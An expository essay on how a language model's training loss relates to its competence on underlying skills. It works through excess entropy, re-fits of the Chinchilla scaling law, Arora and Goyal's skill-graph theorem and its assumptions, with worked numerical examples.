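# How a language model's loss relates to its competence on underlying skills

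## What the loss measures, and what counts as a skill

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. They track progress with a single number, the loss. But people want to know whether the finished model can work out what a pronoun refers to, follow an argument, add two numbers, or do all of these together in a case that its training text never contained. Since about 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to infer such abilities from the loss by statistical argument, assuming that text draws on a large stock of underlying skills. How much these arguments can show depends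 on what the loss measures.

### Loss, entropy and excess entropy

If a model gives probability q to the token that actually follows, its cross-entropy loss on that token is −log q. The model's loss is the average of this quantity over text that the developers kept out of training. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The loss on a token is 0 when q is 1, 0.69 nats when q is one half, and 4.6 nats when q is one in a hundred. An average loss of 1.86 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is about 16%.

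No model can bring the loss to zero, because writers have choices. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, describe those choices with a ground-truth distribution p, the frequencies with which people would continue a given passage. Averaged over p, the loss on the next token splits exactly into two parts:

Σ p(w) log 1/q(w) = Σ p(w) log 1/p(w) + Σ p(w) log p(w)/q(w)

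The sums run over every possible next token w, and the left side is the expected loss. The sum of p(w) log 1/p(w) is the entropy of the next token. It does not contain q, so it is the same for every model. The remaining term is the excess entropy, also called the KL divergence between the two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the model's probabilities match those of people.

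Arora and Goyal illustrate the split with a sentence that Terry Winograd published in 1971, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". Grammar allows "they" to mean either party, but any adult reader knows that it means the councilmen, so the reader's entropy on the question is log 1, which is zero. A model that divides its probability evenly between the two has a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and all of it is excess. If the sentence were changed so that readers also divided evenly, the same model would still have a loss of 0.69 nats, but none of it would be excess. The loss alone cannot separate the two cases, so someone has to ask people how uncertain they are about the continuation. This is why Arora and Goyal insist that nobody can compute excess entropy from a corpus.

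### The Chinchilla law, with numbers

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of a model's size and the amount of its training. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and then used the results to plan a larger one called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Arora and Goyal quote the law in this form, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

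L(N, D) = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret the constant as the loss of an ideal predictor, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". They interpret the term in N as the penalty for using a network of finite size, even a perfectly trained one, and the term in D as the penalty for training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Under this interpretation, the terms in N and D add up to the excess entropy.

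The constant in the quotation is wrong. It is 1.69 in the appendix of the original paper, where the other four numbers match those above. The error doesn't affect Arora and Goyal's theory, because they use only the general shape of the formula and the excess does not involve the constant.

At Chinchilla's own size, the term in N is 0.08 nats and the term in D is 0.16, so the excess is about 0.25 nats. Adding the constant of 1.61 gives a total loss of about 1.86 nats, 13% of which is excess. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten, which takes roughly a hundred times the computation, reduces the excess to 0.12 nats and the loss to 1.73. The excess halves, but the loss falls by just under 7%, and the typical probability of the right token rises only from 16% to 18%.

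Arora and Goyal ask why such a small change in loss accompanies large changes in what models can do. They answer that most of the loss comes from writers' freedom to continue a text in different ways, which no training can remove, and that the model's mistakes are reflected in the remainder, the excess loss. If mistakes fall in proportion to the excess, a hundredfold increase in computation removes about half of them.

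A model can also gain a single skill with little change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on resolving a pronoun, that readers are always certain of the answer, and that a model splits its probability evenly between two candidates. Those tokens add 0.007 nats to the average loss. If a larger model resolves them all correctly, any user would notice the improvement, but it lowers the loss by less than 0.4%.

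The arithmetic shows only that a small fall in loss is compatible with a large gain in ability, not that one produces the other. An equally small fall could come from slightly better predictions of synonyms, punctuation and the conventions of particular websites, spread over millions of tokens, and it would not show up on any test of understanding.

### How firm the constant is

The claim that the excess "halves" depends on the value of the constant, which nobody has measured. The constant is the value that the fitted curve would approach if N and D grew without limit. Arora and Goyal note that equating it with the entropy of language assumes that a model would learn the distribution perfectly in that limit. The curve was fitted to models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so even Chinchilla lies outside its range.

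Later work has moved the constant about. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the original measurements from the vector graphics of a published figure and fitted the same formula to 240 of them. They obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and found two causes for the disagreement. The original team had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, and as a result their optimiser stopped before it had reached the best fit, as the team later confirmed. The printed paper had also rounded the exponent of D from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The following table works out what each version of the law implies at Chinchilla's size and after a tenfold increase in both N and D.

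| Version of the law | Constant | Excess at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss | Excess after tenfold scaling | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As quoted in the skill-graph paper | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.86 | 0.12 | 6.6% |
| As printed in 2022 | 1.69 | 0.25 | 1.94 | 0.12 | 6.3% |
| 2022 fit, unrounded | 1.6934 | 0.23 | 1.92 | 0.11 | 6.0% |
| 2024 re-fit | 1.8172 | 0.16 | 1.97 | 0.07 | 4.4% |

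Under the re-fit, Chinchilla's excess is about a third smaller than in the older figures, and tenfold scaling removes 56% of it while lowering the loss by only 4.4%. That contrast is sharper than before, so the general point still holds, but the figure of 0.25 nats probably should no longer be used.

Other fits give constants different from 1.82. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the same recovered measurements with somewhat different settings and got 1.91 from the standard formula and 1.85 from a formula in which parameters and data interact. On another collection of training runs, called Farseer, the same change of formula reduced the constant from 0.45 almost to zero. They explain that a slowly decaying term and a constant can stand in for each other when no run comes near the level where the loss flattens out. The data then determine the sum of the two but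 not how much each contributes, so they do not conclude that language has no entropy.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how errors in the parameter counts affect the constant. They deliberately shifted every model's count by up to about 40 million in either direction, the sort of error that arises when one team counts the embedding parameters and another leaves them out. The constant ranged from 1.565 to 1.897. They call this a gentle rise, and it is for their question, the best ratio of tokens to parameters. But that range of 0.33 nats is larger than an excess of 0.16 or 0.25 nats. The true parameter counts are far less uncertain than these shifts, so the range overstates the real uncertainty from this source.

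Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) give the newest and most general warning in *Ambiguous Fits*. For four published sets of scaling runs, including the Chinchilla measurements, they searched for parameter values that fit the data at least as well as those the standard procedure returns. When they extrapolated the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training run, the predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Part of that spread comes from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the best attainable. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

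Direct estimates of the entropy of English do not confirm that the constant, 1.69 nats per token, measures the entropy of text either. A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy, a standard result restated in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), and the bound depends on how much context the model sees. Claude Shannon had human subjects guess the next letter, and he read his results as levelling off at about 100 characters of context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that estimates made with language models keep falling, in many cases, to about 10,000 characters. Roughly converted, 1.69 nats is 2.4 bits per token, or 0.6 to 0.8 bits per character at three or four characters per token. This is the same order of magnitude as Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character. Closer agreement should not be expected, because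 the training mixture also included computer code and the figure changes with the tokenizer.

If two models use the same tokens and are tested on the same text, the difference between their losses is exactly the difference between their excess entropies, because the constant entropy term cancels. The uncertainty of the extrapolation therefore doesn't affect arguments that use only such differences, but it fully affects those that depend on what fraction of the excess has gone or how much is left.

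### Three meanings of "skill"

The term "skill" is also poorly defined. Researchers use it for at least three kinds of thing, and a result about one may not hold for another.

Arora and Goyal define a skill as something a reader needs in order to understand certain passages, which they call text-pieces. They picture a graph that links each text-piece to the skills it requires, but the theory does not need a list of those skills. A model's competence on a skill is the fraction of multiple-choice questions it answers correctly on text-pieces linked to that skill. Competence therefore ranges from 0 to 1, and it does not describe how the model arrives at its answers.

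In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, skills are inside the network. Each skill is an indivisible piece of knowledge or procedure, called a quantum, that the network has either learned or not. On this view, evidence for a skill would have to come at least partly from examining the network's internal workings.

A third usage of "skill" comes from the statistics of test scores. Researchers collect the scores of many models on many benchmarks and extract a few factors that account for most of the correlation between scores. They name each factor, such as "reasoning" or "factual knowledge", after the tests that correlate most strongly with it. A skill in this sense is defined by a set of models and tests, so it cannot be derived from a single model's score on one test, and it can change when researchers add a new family of models.

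In the graded sense, a model that answers 80% of questions about pronouns correctly has a competence of 0.8 on pronoun resolution. Internally, the model might have eight of ten equally useful procedures for different sorts of pronoun, or it might have no procedure for pronouns at all, only associations between words that give the right answer 80% of the time. A factor analysis across models might find no separate factor for pronoun resolution, if every model that is good at it is also good at everything else. The loss bears most directly on graded competence, because both are averages over text. Drawing conclusions from the loss about internal procedures or factors requires further assumptions.

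### Emergence and suddenness

"Emergence" has also been used in two senses. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) trace the definition that most academic papers use to Wei and colleagues, who in 2022 called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Wei and colleagues added that extending a scaling law from small models would not have predicted such an ability, and that performance is typically near chance until some critical scale and well above chance beyond it.

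An ability can appear with scale without appearing suddenly. Imagine a test with four options per question on which successively larger models score 25%, 31%, 40%, 52% and 66%. The smallest model is guessing and the largest clearly is not, but the scores rise gradually, and someone who had seen the first three could have roughly predicted the other two. Arora and Goyal think that most tasks look like this, and prefer the term "slow emergence". Berti and colleagues go further and argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense of the physicist Philip Anderson, for whom a large system has properties that call for laws of their own. They would rather see evidence of a new mechanism inside the network. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued have not yet been checked for such a mechanism. It therefore seems best to use "emergence"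 to mean only that an ability appears with scale, and to treat how quickly it appears as a separate empirical question.

Inferring new abilities from a lower loss takes several steps, any of which can fail even if the others hold. The lower loss has to lead to fewer wrong answers to questions about the text. The remaining wrong answers have to be distributed so that competence rises on most individual skills. Competence on individual skills then has to extend to combinations of them, nearly all of which are missing from the training text. Finally, the theory has to explain why scores on some benchmarks change abruptly when all these averages change gradually.

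## From lower loss to fewer wrong answers

Ordinary text seldom includes a question about who "they" refers to, so misreading the pronoun affects a model's loss only through its predictions of later words. Suppose a newspaper story contains Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, and the next sentence begins "Afraid of a riot, the". If readers are certain that "councilmen" comes next, a model that gives "councilmen" and "demonstrators" a probability of 1/2 each has the same log 2 of excess entropy on that word.

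To resolve the pronoun, a reader has to know that demonstrations can turn violent and that councilmen dislike violence, and the sentence contains neither fact. Arora and Goyal reason that ambiguous pronouns are common enough in English that a model unable to resolve them would have excess entropy in many places, so reducing the excess tends to reduce these errors. To count the errors, they add a cloze question after the sentence, "Who feared violence?", with the two parties as the possible answers. Language models from about 2016 gave the two answers roughly equal probability on such questions. An even split gives a loss of log 2 on the question, the same as on the later word.

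The Cloze Sufficiency Assumption extends this equality to all text. It states that a pre-trained model's prediction loss on cloze questions, averaged over the distribution of text-pieces, closely tracks its excess entropy on ordinary next-word prediction, "within a small multiplicative factor like 1.1". An unspecified process inserts the questions at test time, clearly marked and in simple English, and may tailor them to the model. The model has to choose the answer but not predict the question.

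Arora and Goyal say that a model makes a mistake on a text-piece if its total loss on the questions there is at least 1/2. If the average total is δ, the model makes mistakes on at most a fraction 2δ of text-pieces. With one question per text-piece and an excess of 0.16 nats, the re-fitted figure for Chinchilla, that limit is 32%, or 35% with the factor of 1.1. With four questions per text-piece, each with the same average loss, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. The assumption as worded doesn't specify the number of questions, so it is better suited to claims about how mistakes change with scale than about how many there are.

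Tailoring the questions to each model makes the assumption more plausible but harder to test. A small model and a large one may make different mistakes, and a single fixed set of questions could miss some of them. But if each model gets its own questions, a lower loss for the larger model doesn't guarantee that it would do better on the smaller model's questions. Arora and Goyal also concede that some skills don't suit multiple-choice questions. For example, a question about irony has to include an option that explains the irony.

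### The support from Pinsker's inequality

Arora and Goyal support the assumption with a theorem about a single position in a text. If the model's excess entropy at that position is ε, there is a question with two possible answers that the model answers wrongly with probability at most √(2ε).

The question in the proof is which of two lists contains the next word. List A contains every word that people use at that position more often than the model predicts, and list B contains the rest. Suppose that after "She poured the" people write "tea" 50% of the time, "wine" 30% and "milk" 20%, while the model gives these words 40%, 25% and 35%. List A is then "tea" and "wine". People choose a word from list A 80% of the time, and the model gives the list a probability of 65%, so the gap is 15 percentage points. This is the largest gap that any division of the words can produce, and statisticians call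 it the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds this distance in terms of ε.

The standard form of the inequality gives √(ε/2), half of what the theorem states. The larger figure limits the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. The theorem is therefore correct but looser than necessary. The table below gives both limits for the example above and four others.

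| Case | Excess entropy ε (nats) | Actual gap | Standard limit √(ε/2) | Limit in the theorem √(2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She poured the" | 0.054 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Readers evenly split, model 60 to 40 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Readers certain, model 98% right | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Readers certain, model evenly split (Winograd) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| Word that people use 1% of the time, model gives it one in a million | 0.082 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

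For Winograd's sentence, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of error is above 1, so it is uninformative for the example that motivates the theorem. The standard form gives a bound of 0.59, while the true probability is 0.50.

Arora and Goyal call the word-list question fairly artificial, and nobody would use it to test comprehension. "Wrong" also has an unusual meaning here, because the theorem limits a difference in frequencies, which equals an error rate only when the question has one right answer. For example, two people who each independently choose from list A 80% of the time will disagree in 32% of cases, even though their distributions are identical.

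A larger difficulty is that the assumption is linear, while the theorem's limit on errors is proportional to the square root of the excess, ε. Under the assumption, halving the excess halves the loss on the questions. Under the theorem, reducing ε from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the limit only from 0.20 to 0.14, and halving the limit requires cutting the excess to a quarter. Tenfold scaling of parameters and data roughly halves the excess. That is enough to halve the loss on the questions under the assumption, but halving the limit on errors by the theorem alone takes about a hundredfold increase in both. This calculation uses Arora and Goyal's formulas but is not a result they report, and actual errors may be well below the limit.

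The table suggests that the linear version is reasonable where readers are certain which side of the question is right. There, the model's probability of error is at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is always less than the excess ε and almost proportional to it when ε is small. The square root is needed where readers are divided. A model that gives 60% to something people choose half the time has an excess of 0.02 nats, but it hasn't misunderstood anything. Since Arora and Goyal have in mind questions that people can answer perfectly, their assumption is more plausible than their theorem makes it look. But it holds only to the extent that the excess comes from places where there is something definite to misunderstand. In the last row it comes from elsewhere, because a model that gives too little probability to a rare continuation has a substantial excess but almost never gives a different answer.

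### An earlier theorem about classification

Three years earlier, Sanjeev Arora had helped prove a similar result without assuming anything about comprehension questions. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, treat text classification as sentence completion. To decide whether a film review is favourable, one can append "This movie is" and compare the model's probabilities for "good", "boring" and other adjectives of praise or criticism. They make the comparison with a linear classifier, which multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.

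They call a task natural, with parameters τ and B, if such a classifier, applied to the true next-word probabilities and with no weight larger than B in size, has a classification loss of at most τ. If a model's excess entropy over the whole corpus is ε, they prove that some linear classifier on its probabilities has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/c)

Here c (γ in the paper) measures how well the corpus covers the task. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the corpus, c is 0.001. The proof again uses Pinsker's inequality. Dividing by c allows for the worst case, in which all the model's excess loss falls on film reviews, making it a thousand times the average there.

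The guarantee is weak in that worst case. On the hinge loss, a common measure for classifiers, a classifier that ignores the text scores 1. Even with the most favourable values, τ = 0 and B = 1, the guarantee for a task with c = 0.001 beats that score only if ε is below 0.0005 nats, about 300 times smaller than Chinchilla's re-fitted excess. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a refined version in which c depends on where the model errs. If its errors are unrelated to the kind of text, c rises to about 1, and an excess of 0.16 nats gives a limit of 0.57. The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on how evenly a model's errors are spread, which its average loss doesn't measure.

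Their experiments support the recasting itself. Using a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, they classified sentences from film reviews by the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words and got 82.6% right. A classifier using all 768 of the model's internal features got 87.5%. Adding a task-specific prompt raised the word-based classifier's accuracy to 85.4%. They also found that classification loss varied roughly with the square root of the excess, which is some evidence that the slower relation is more than a weakness of the proof. However, the theorem covers only classification, and the weights must still be fitted on labelled examples. Arora and Goyal's unproven assumption covers every kind of understanding that a cloze question can test, with no training on the questions.

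### How much of the excess is misunderstanding

People who understand a text are surprisingly bad at predicting it. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 participants make 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages of web text. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, and hardly improved with practice. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. The gap between people and models was considerably smaller when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, which they think may reflect people's unfamiliarity with tokens or the models' wide knowledge of rare names.

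Much of what a model learns in lowering its loss is therefore unnecessary for a competent reader. This probably includes the frequencies of names, the layout of web pages and how a tokenizer splits words. The experiment doesn't show how much of a large model's excess loss still comes from such surface regularities. A large model may already have learned most of them, in which case misunderstandings could make up a growing share of the remaining excess. Finding out would require asking readers.

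Frequent words also count heavily in the average loss. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that enlarging the token vocabulary of a model with 85 million parameters lowered the loss on the 2,500 most frequent words and raised it on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss fell because the frequent words outweighed the others. The same happened with 450 million parameters. The result shows that average loss can fall while predictions get worse on rare words, which often carry specialised content. It doesn't show that ordinary scaling harms rare words, because the models also differed in their tokenizers.

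In other cases, a small difference in average loss reflects one identifiable ability. *Zoology* (Simran Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared models that use attention, which relates each token directly to all earlier ones, with more efficient models built on gated convolutions, which apply fixed filters to the text. It singled out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same passage but rarely in training, such as a surname that follows a first name for the second time. These were 6.4% of the tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap in loss between the two kinds of model, on average. An attention model with 125 million parameters had an overall loss of 2.40 nats, and a somewhat larger convolutional model called Hyena had 2.45. On the repeated pairs, their losses were 0.77 and 1.61.

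Both models predict the same tokens, so these differences are differences in excess entropy. They average a few hundredths of a nat and are concentrated where the text has a definite answer, which is close to what the Winograd argument requires. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) describes a similar pattern in newer models with a memory of fixed size, whose loss on such repeated pairs is 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than that of attention. When a rare token appears for the first time, all the models have a similarly high loss. But recalling a name is a modest sort of understanding, and both comparisons are between designs, so they don't show which errors disappear when one design grows.

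Another way to divide the loss separates the order in which a model ranks the possible tokens from the probabilities it gives them. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, let e be the number of tokens that the model ranks above the right one, so that e is 0 when the right token comes first. Write p(e) for the share of positions with rank e, and Q(e) for the geometric mean of the probabilities that the right token receives at those positions. With C the sum of all the Q(e), and q(e) = Q(e)/C, the loss is exactly

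−Σ p(e) log p(e) + Σ p(e) log [p(e)/q(e)] − log C

The loss can be split into three terms, called Error-Entropy, Self-Alignment and Confidence. Across 32 models, only Error-Entropy followed a steady power law with model size, and its share of the loss shrank as models grew. On Wikipedia text, a power law accounted for 86% of the variation in Error-Entropy, 84% in the whole loss, 36% in Self-Alignment and 2% in Confidence.

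This matters for cloze questions because a model that picks its top-ranked answer will give the same answers if its probabilities change but their order doesn't. Part of a fall in loss can therefore change none of its answers. But Error-Entropy isn't an error rate. It would be zero for a model that always ranked the right token fifth. It also stays above zero for an ideal predictor, because writers have choices about what comes next and Yan and colleagues split the whole loss, not just the excess over an ideal predictor's loss.

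The average loss could fall because every prediction improves slightly or because the model gets a few more tokens right at a time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped within a short stretch of training and levelled off again, and the timing was similar when they repeated a run with a different random seed. They could reconstruct the smooth fall in average loss from the timing of these drops. This is some evidence that a lower loss means fewer mistakes, though a model that learns a token this way could as easily be learning a piece of formatting as learning to resolve a pronoun.

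Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to find the tokens that matter, using an idea from Arora and Goyal. In *Capability Salience Vector*, they gave each token in 550 passages a weight, fitted so that the weighted loss of smaller models would predict their benchmark scores, and then predicted the scores of larger models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the typical error was about 4 percentage points with the weighted loss and 15 with the plain average. On BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, the errors were about 5 and 24 points. The weighted loss gave better predictions on five of the six benchmarks, all except HellaSwag, a test of common sense. For BBH, the heavily weighted tokens were ones that a model could predict only by combining earlier information.

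Some of this advantage comes from the method, because Ge and colleagues chose the weights to fit scores and took the passages from the benchmarks themselves. Their models also came from several families with different training data, and the plain average may well do better within one family. The loss on the correct answers alone, which resembles a cloze loss, predicted scores worse than the plain average on all six benchmarks, which casts some doubt on the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption. Ge and colleagues attribute this result to biases from each family's training data. If they are right, even the loss on the questions themselves is an unreliable guide to the number of wrong answers when the models have learned from different text.

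## From fewer wrong answers to competence on single skills

A model that makes mistakes on 10% of text-pieces might be wrong a tenth of the time on every skill, or it might know nothing about a few skills and be nearly perfect on the rest. The share of wrong answers doesn't distinguish these cases. Arora and Goyal prove a theorem that limits how unevenly the mistakes can be spread across skills. The proof relies on an assumption about how texts combine skills and uses no facts about neural networks.

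### The skill graph

The theorem concerns a graph in which edges link each text-piece to the skills a reader needs to answer its cloze questions. A text-piece containing Winograd's sentence would have edges to pronoun resolution, to understanding causes (the reader has to interpret "because") and to knowledge about permits, councilmen and demonstrators.

In the simplest version, every text-piece needs exactly k skills, each drawn independently at random from the full list of skills. An unknown process then produces a passage that needs those skills, and another adds the questions. The list of skills can be very long but must be much shorter than the list of possible text-pieces. Unless stated otherwise, the arithmetic below uses the uniform case, in which all skills are equally common and all text-pieces are equally likely.

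The error set consists of the text-pieces on which the model makes a mistake, and θ is the fraction of all text-pieces that are in this set. A skill's error rate is the fraction of its edges that lead into the error set, and the model's competence on the skill is one minus that rate. A text-piece that needs eight skills counts towards the model's competence on all eight.

### Why the mistakes could be anywhere

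Although every text-piece has a random set of skills, the error rate on a single skill can be far from θ, because the model's mistakes may depend on the skills involved. A model that cannot handle irony, for example, will make its mistakes on ironic texts. The model was also trained on text from the same distribution, so the error set may depend on the graph in ways that nobody understands. Arora and Goyal therefore treat the error set as arbitrary, so their guarantee has to hold for every possible error set of a given size, including one that an adversary chose after studying the whole graph.

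They also warn against an equation that sets the average failure rate over skills equal to k times the average loss over text-pieces. The factor of k is wrong, but a similar equation without it holds in the uniform case. Every text-piece has k edges and every skill has nearly the same number of edges, so the error rate averaged over skills is θ regardless of which text-pieces the model gets wrong. But an average of 10% could mean a 10% error rate on every skill, or complete failure on a tenth of them and no errors on the rest.

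The average does give a weak guarantee about individual skills. With θ = 0.10, if more than a fifth of skills had error rates above 50%, the average over all skills would exceed 10%. So at least 80% of skills must have an error rate of at most 50%. This follows from Markov's inequality and does not depend on skills being mixed randomly.

### The theorem

Random mixing makes that extreme case impossible. For a fifth of the skills to have an error rate of 50% when θ is 0.10, those skills would have to receive every edge from the error set, so every text-piece in that set would need only skills from that fifth. With k = 8, the probability that all of a text-piece's skills come from a given fifth is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. Such text-pieces are far too rare to make up a tenth of the total, so the adversary has to include text-pieces that also need other skills.

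The theorem makes this precise. Choose a share of skills α to leave without a guarantee and a factor β greater than 1, with αβ less than 1. If

kθ · KL(αβ‖α) > H(θ)

then at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, whatever the error set. The two functions, in bits, are

H(θ) = θ log₂(1/θ) + (1 − θ) log₂(1/(1 − θ))

KL(x‖α) = x log₂(x/α) + (1 − x) log₂((1 − x)/(1 − α))

Arora and Goyal write the condition in a longer but equivalent form. H(θ) measures how much freedom the adversary has in choosing the error set. The other side of the condition grows with the number of skills per text-piece, because each additional randomly drawn skill makes it harder to find text-pieces whose skills all come from the same small group.

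For k = 8 and θ = 0.10, H(θ) is 0.469 and kθ is 0.8, so the KL term must exceed 0.586. With α = 0.2, this happens once αβ is above 0.613, so β is about 3.07. At least 80% of skills then have an error rate of at most about 31%.

### How the proof works

The proof shows that the expected number of "bad" pairs is almost zero. A pair consists of any θN of the N text-pieces and any set containing a share α of the skills. It is bad if at least a share αβ of the edges from those text-pieces lead to those skills. If more than a share α of skills had error rates above βθ, some of those skills would form a bad pair with the error set, so a graph without bad pairs satisfies the theorem.

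The chosen text-pieces have kθN edges, and each edge independently reaches the chosen skills with probability α. The probability that a share αβ or more of them do so is roughly 2 to the power −kθN·KL(αβ‖α). There are roughly 2 to the power N·H(θ) ways to choose the text-pieces. The number of ways to choose the skills hardly matters, because skills are so much less numerous. Multiplying gives the expected number of bad pairs, roughly

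2^(N[H(θ) − kθ · KL(αβ‖α)])

The theorem's condition makes the exponent negative. If αβ in the example above is increased to 0.65, the exponent is −0.081 for each text-piece, so with a million text-pieces the expected number of bad pairs is about 2 to the power −81,000. With αβ = 0.5, the exponent is positive, so the argument proves nothing.

### What the guarantee amounts to

The following table gives limits that hold for at least 80% of skills. The values in the theorem column come from solving the theorem's condition numerically. Arora and Goyal publish curves rather than these numbers, although they use 80% and 16% together to explain how to read a curve.

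The last column comes from a direct calculation of the worst error set, which is not in their paper. For a given fifth of the skills, this set consists of the text-pieces that need the most skills from that fifth. With k = 8, about 5.6% of text-pieces need four or more of them. At θ = 0.10, the worst error set contains all of these, and the rest of it is text-pieces that need three. The skills in that fifth then have an error rate of 23%. Like the theorem, this calculation assumes far more text-pieces than skills.

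| Share of text-pieces with mistakes, θ | Skills per text-piece, k | Limit from the average alone | Limit from the theorem | Worst case by direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | none | none | 79% |
| 0.32 | 8 | none | 82% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 8 | none | 67% | 48% |
| 0.14 | 8 | 70% | 41% | 31% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 16 | 50% | 24% | 19% |
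| 0.05 | 8 | 25% | 16% | 13% |

The proof's bound is looser than the actual worst case in every row, but under either calculation random mixing gives moderate protection against errors concentrating on some skills. In the worst case, a model that makes mistakes on a tenth of text-pieces can still have more than twice that error rate on a fifth of the skills.

Chinchilla's place in the table depends on its θ, which under the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption, with one question per text-piece, is at most about twice its excess entropy. This assumes the loss of 1/2 that counts as a mistake is in nats. The older excess-entropy figure of 0.25 nats gives θ = 0.50, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. Scaling parameters and data tenfold lowers θ to about 0.25 and the limit to 67%. The re-fitted law gives a θ of 0.32 before scaling and 0.14 after, with limits of 82% and 41%.

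These are ceilings, and a model's true θ may be much lower. They also depend on an arbitrary threshold. In *Emergent behaviors in LLMs and our current understanding*, slides for a Princeton course, Chen and Arora (2024) suggest counting a mistake when the excess is above log₂(3/2) bits (0.41 nats), which would raise every ceiling on θ by about a quarter. They describe the result as a minimum guaranteed competence and say that actual competence could be higher. The theorem explains why competence should spread across skills as mistakes become rarer, but with these numbers it is too weak to certify the competence of a model of Chinchilla's size.

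The value of k matters as well, and nobody has measured it for ordinary text. *SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison. A language model listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions from five benchmarks and named 2.9 per question on average. With k = 3 and θ = 0.10, the theorem's limit is 44%, only slightly better than the 50% from the average alone. A text-piece is usually longer than a benchmark question, so it may well need more skills.

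But k also depends on how finely one divides skills. The study's labels included 13,276 different phrases. After Arda and colleagues merged them into 100 broader skills, the average question needed only 1.5 of them. A finer list raises k and appears to strengthen the guarantee, but many narrow skills, such as two steps of the same algebraic procedure, will nearly always occur together, so they don't count as independent draws.

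Arora and Goyal predict that, for the same θ, more complex text (such as college texts compared with primary school texts) should be better at producing skills, because each text-piece mixes more of them, which means a larger k. The prediction requires the loss to fall equally fast on both kinds of text. If each additional skill gives the model another chance to fail, the more complex text will also have a larger θ, which could cancel some or all of the benefit.

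### Does text mix skills at random?

Chen and Arora call the random draw of skills the Mixing Assumption and present it as the theory's structural assumption about language. They suggest that it may make text unusually easy to learn from. Arora and Goyal defend the assumption with Winograd's example of ambiguous pronouns, which occur in all sorts of situations, each requiring different knowledge of the world. The assumption is plausible for general skills such as resolving pronouns or following a causal explanation, which text on nearly every subject requires.

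It is much less plausible for specialised skills. A passage that requires knowledge of integrals is more likely than a random passage to require algebra, and less likely to require knowledge of medieval law. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found a similar pattern inside the language model Gemma-2-2b. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active together in the same stretch of 256 tokens.

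When they divided the features into two groups by how often the features occurred together, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Dividing them into three groups mainly split the English group into short messages and dialogue, and long scientific papers. If features were drawn independently, the groups would not match subjects. Features are only a stand-in for skills, since a feature can represent a topic or format that no reader has to master. But the comparison is relevant because a stretch of 256 tokens is about as long as a short text-piece.

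Clustering can remove the theorem's guarantee entirely. If skills always occurred in fixed bundles of eight, a text-piece with eight skills would involve only one random draw. A model could fail on every text-piece that uses a particular tenth of the bundles and be perfect on everything else. With θ = 0.10, the limit for 80% of skills would return to the 50% that follows from the average. Real text is surely between this extreme and independence, so its effective number of draws is probably smaller than the number of skills a reader would list.

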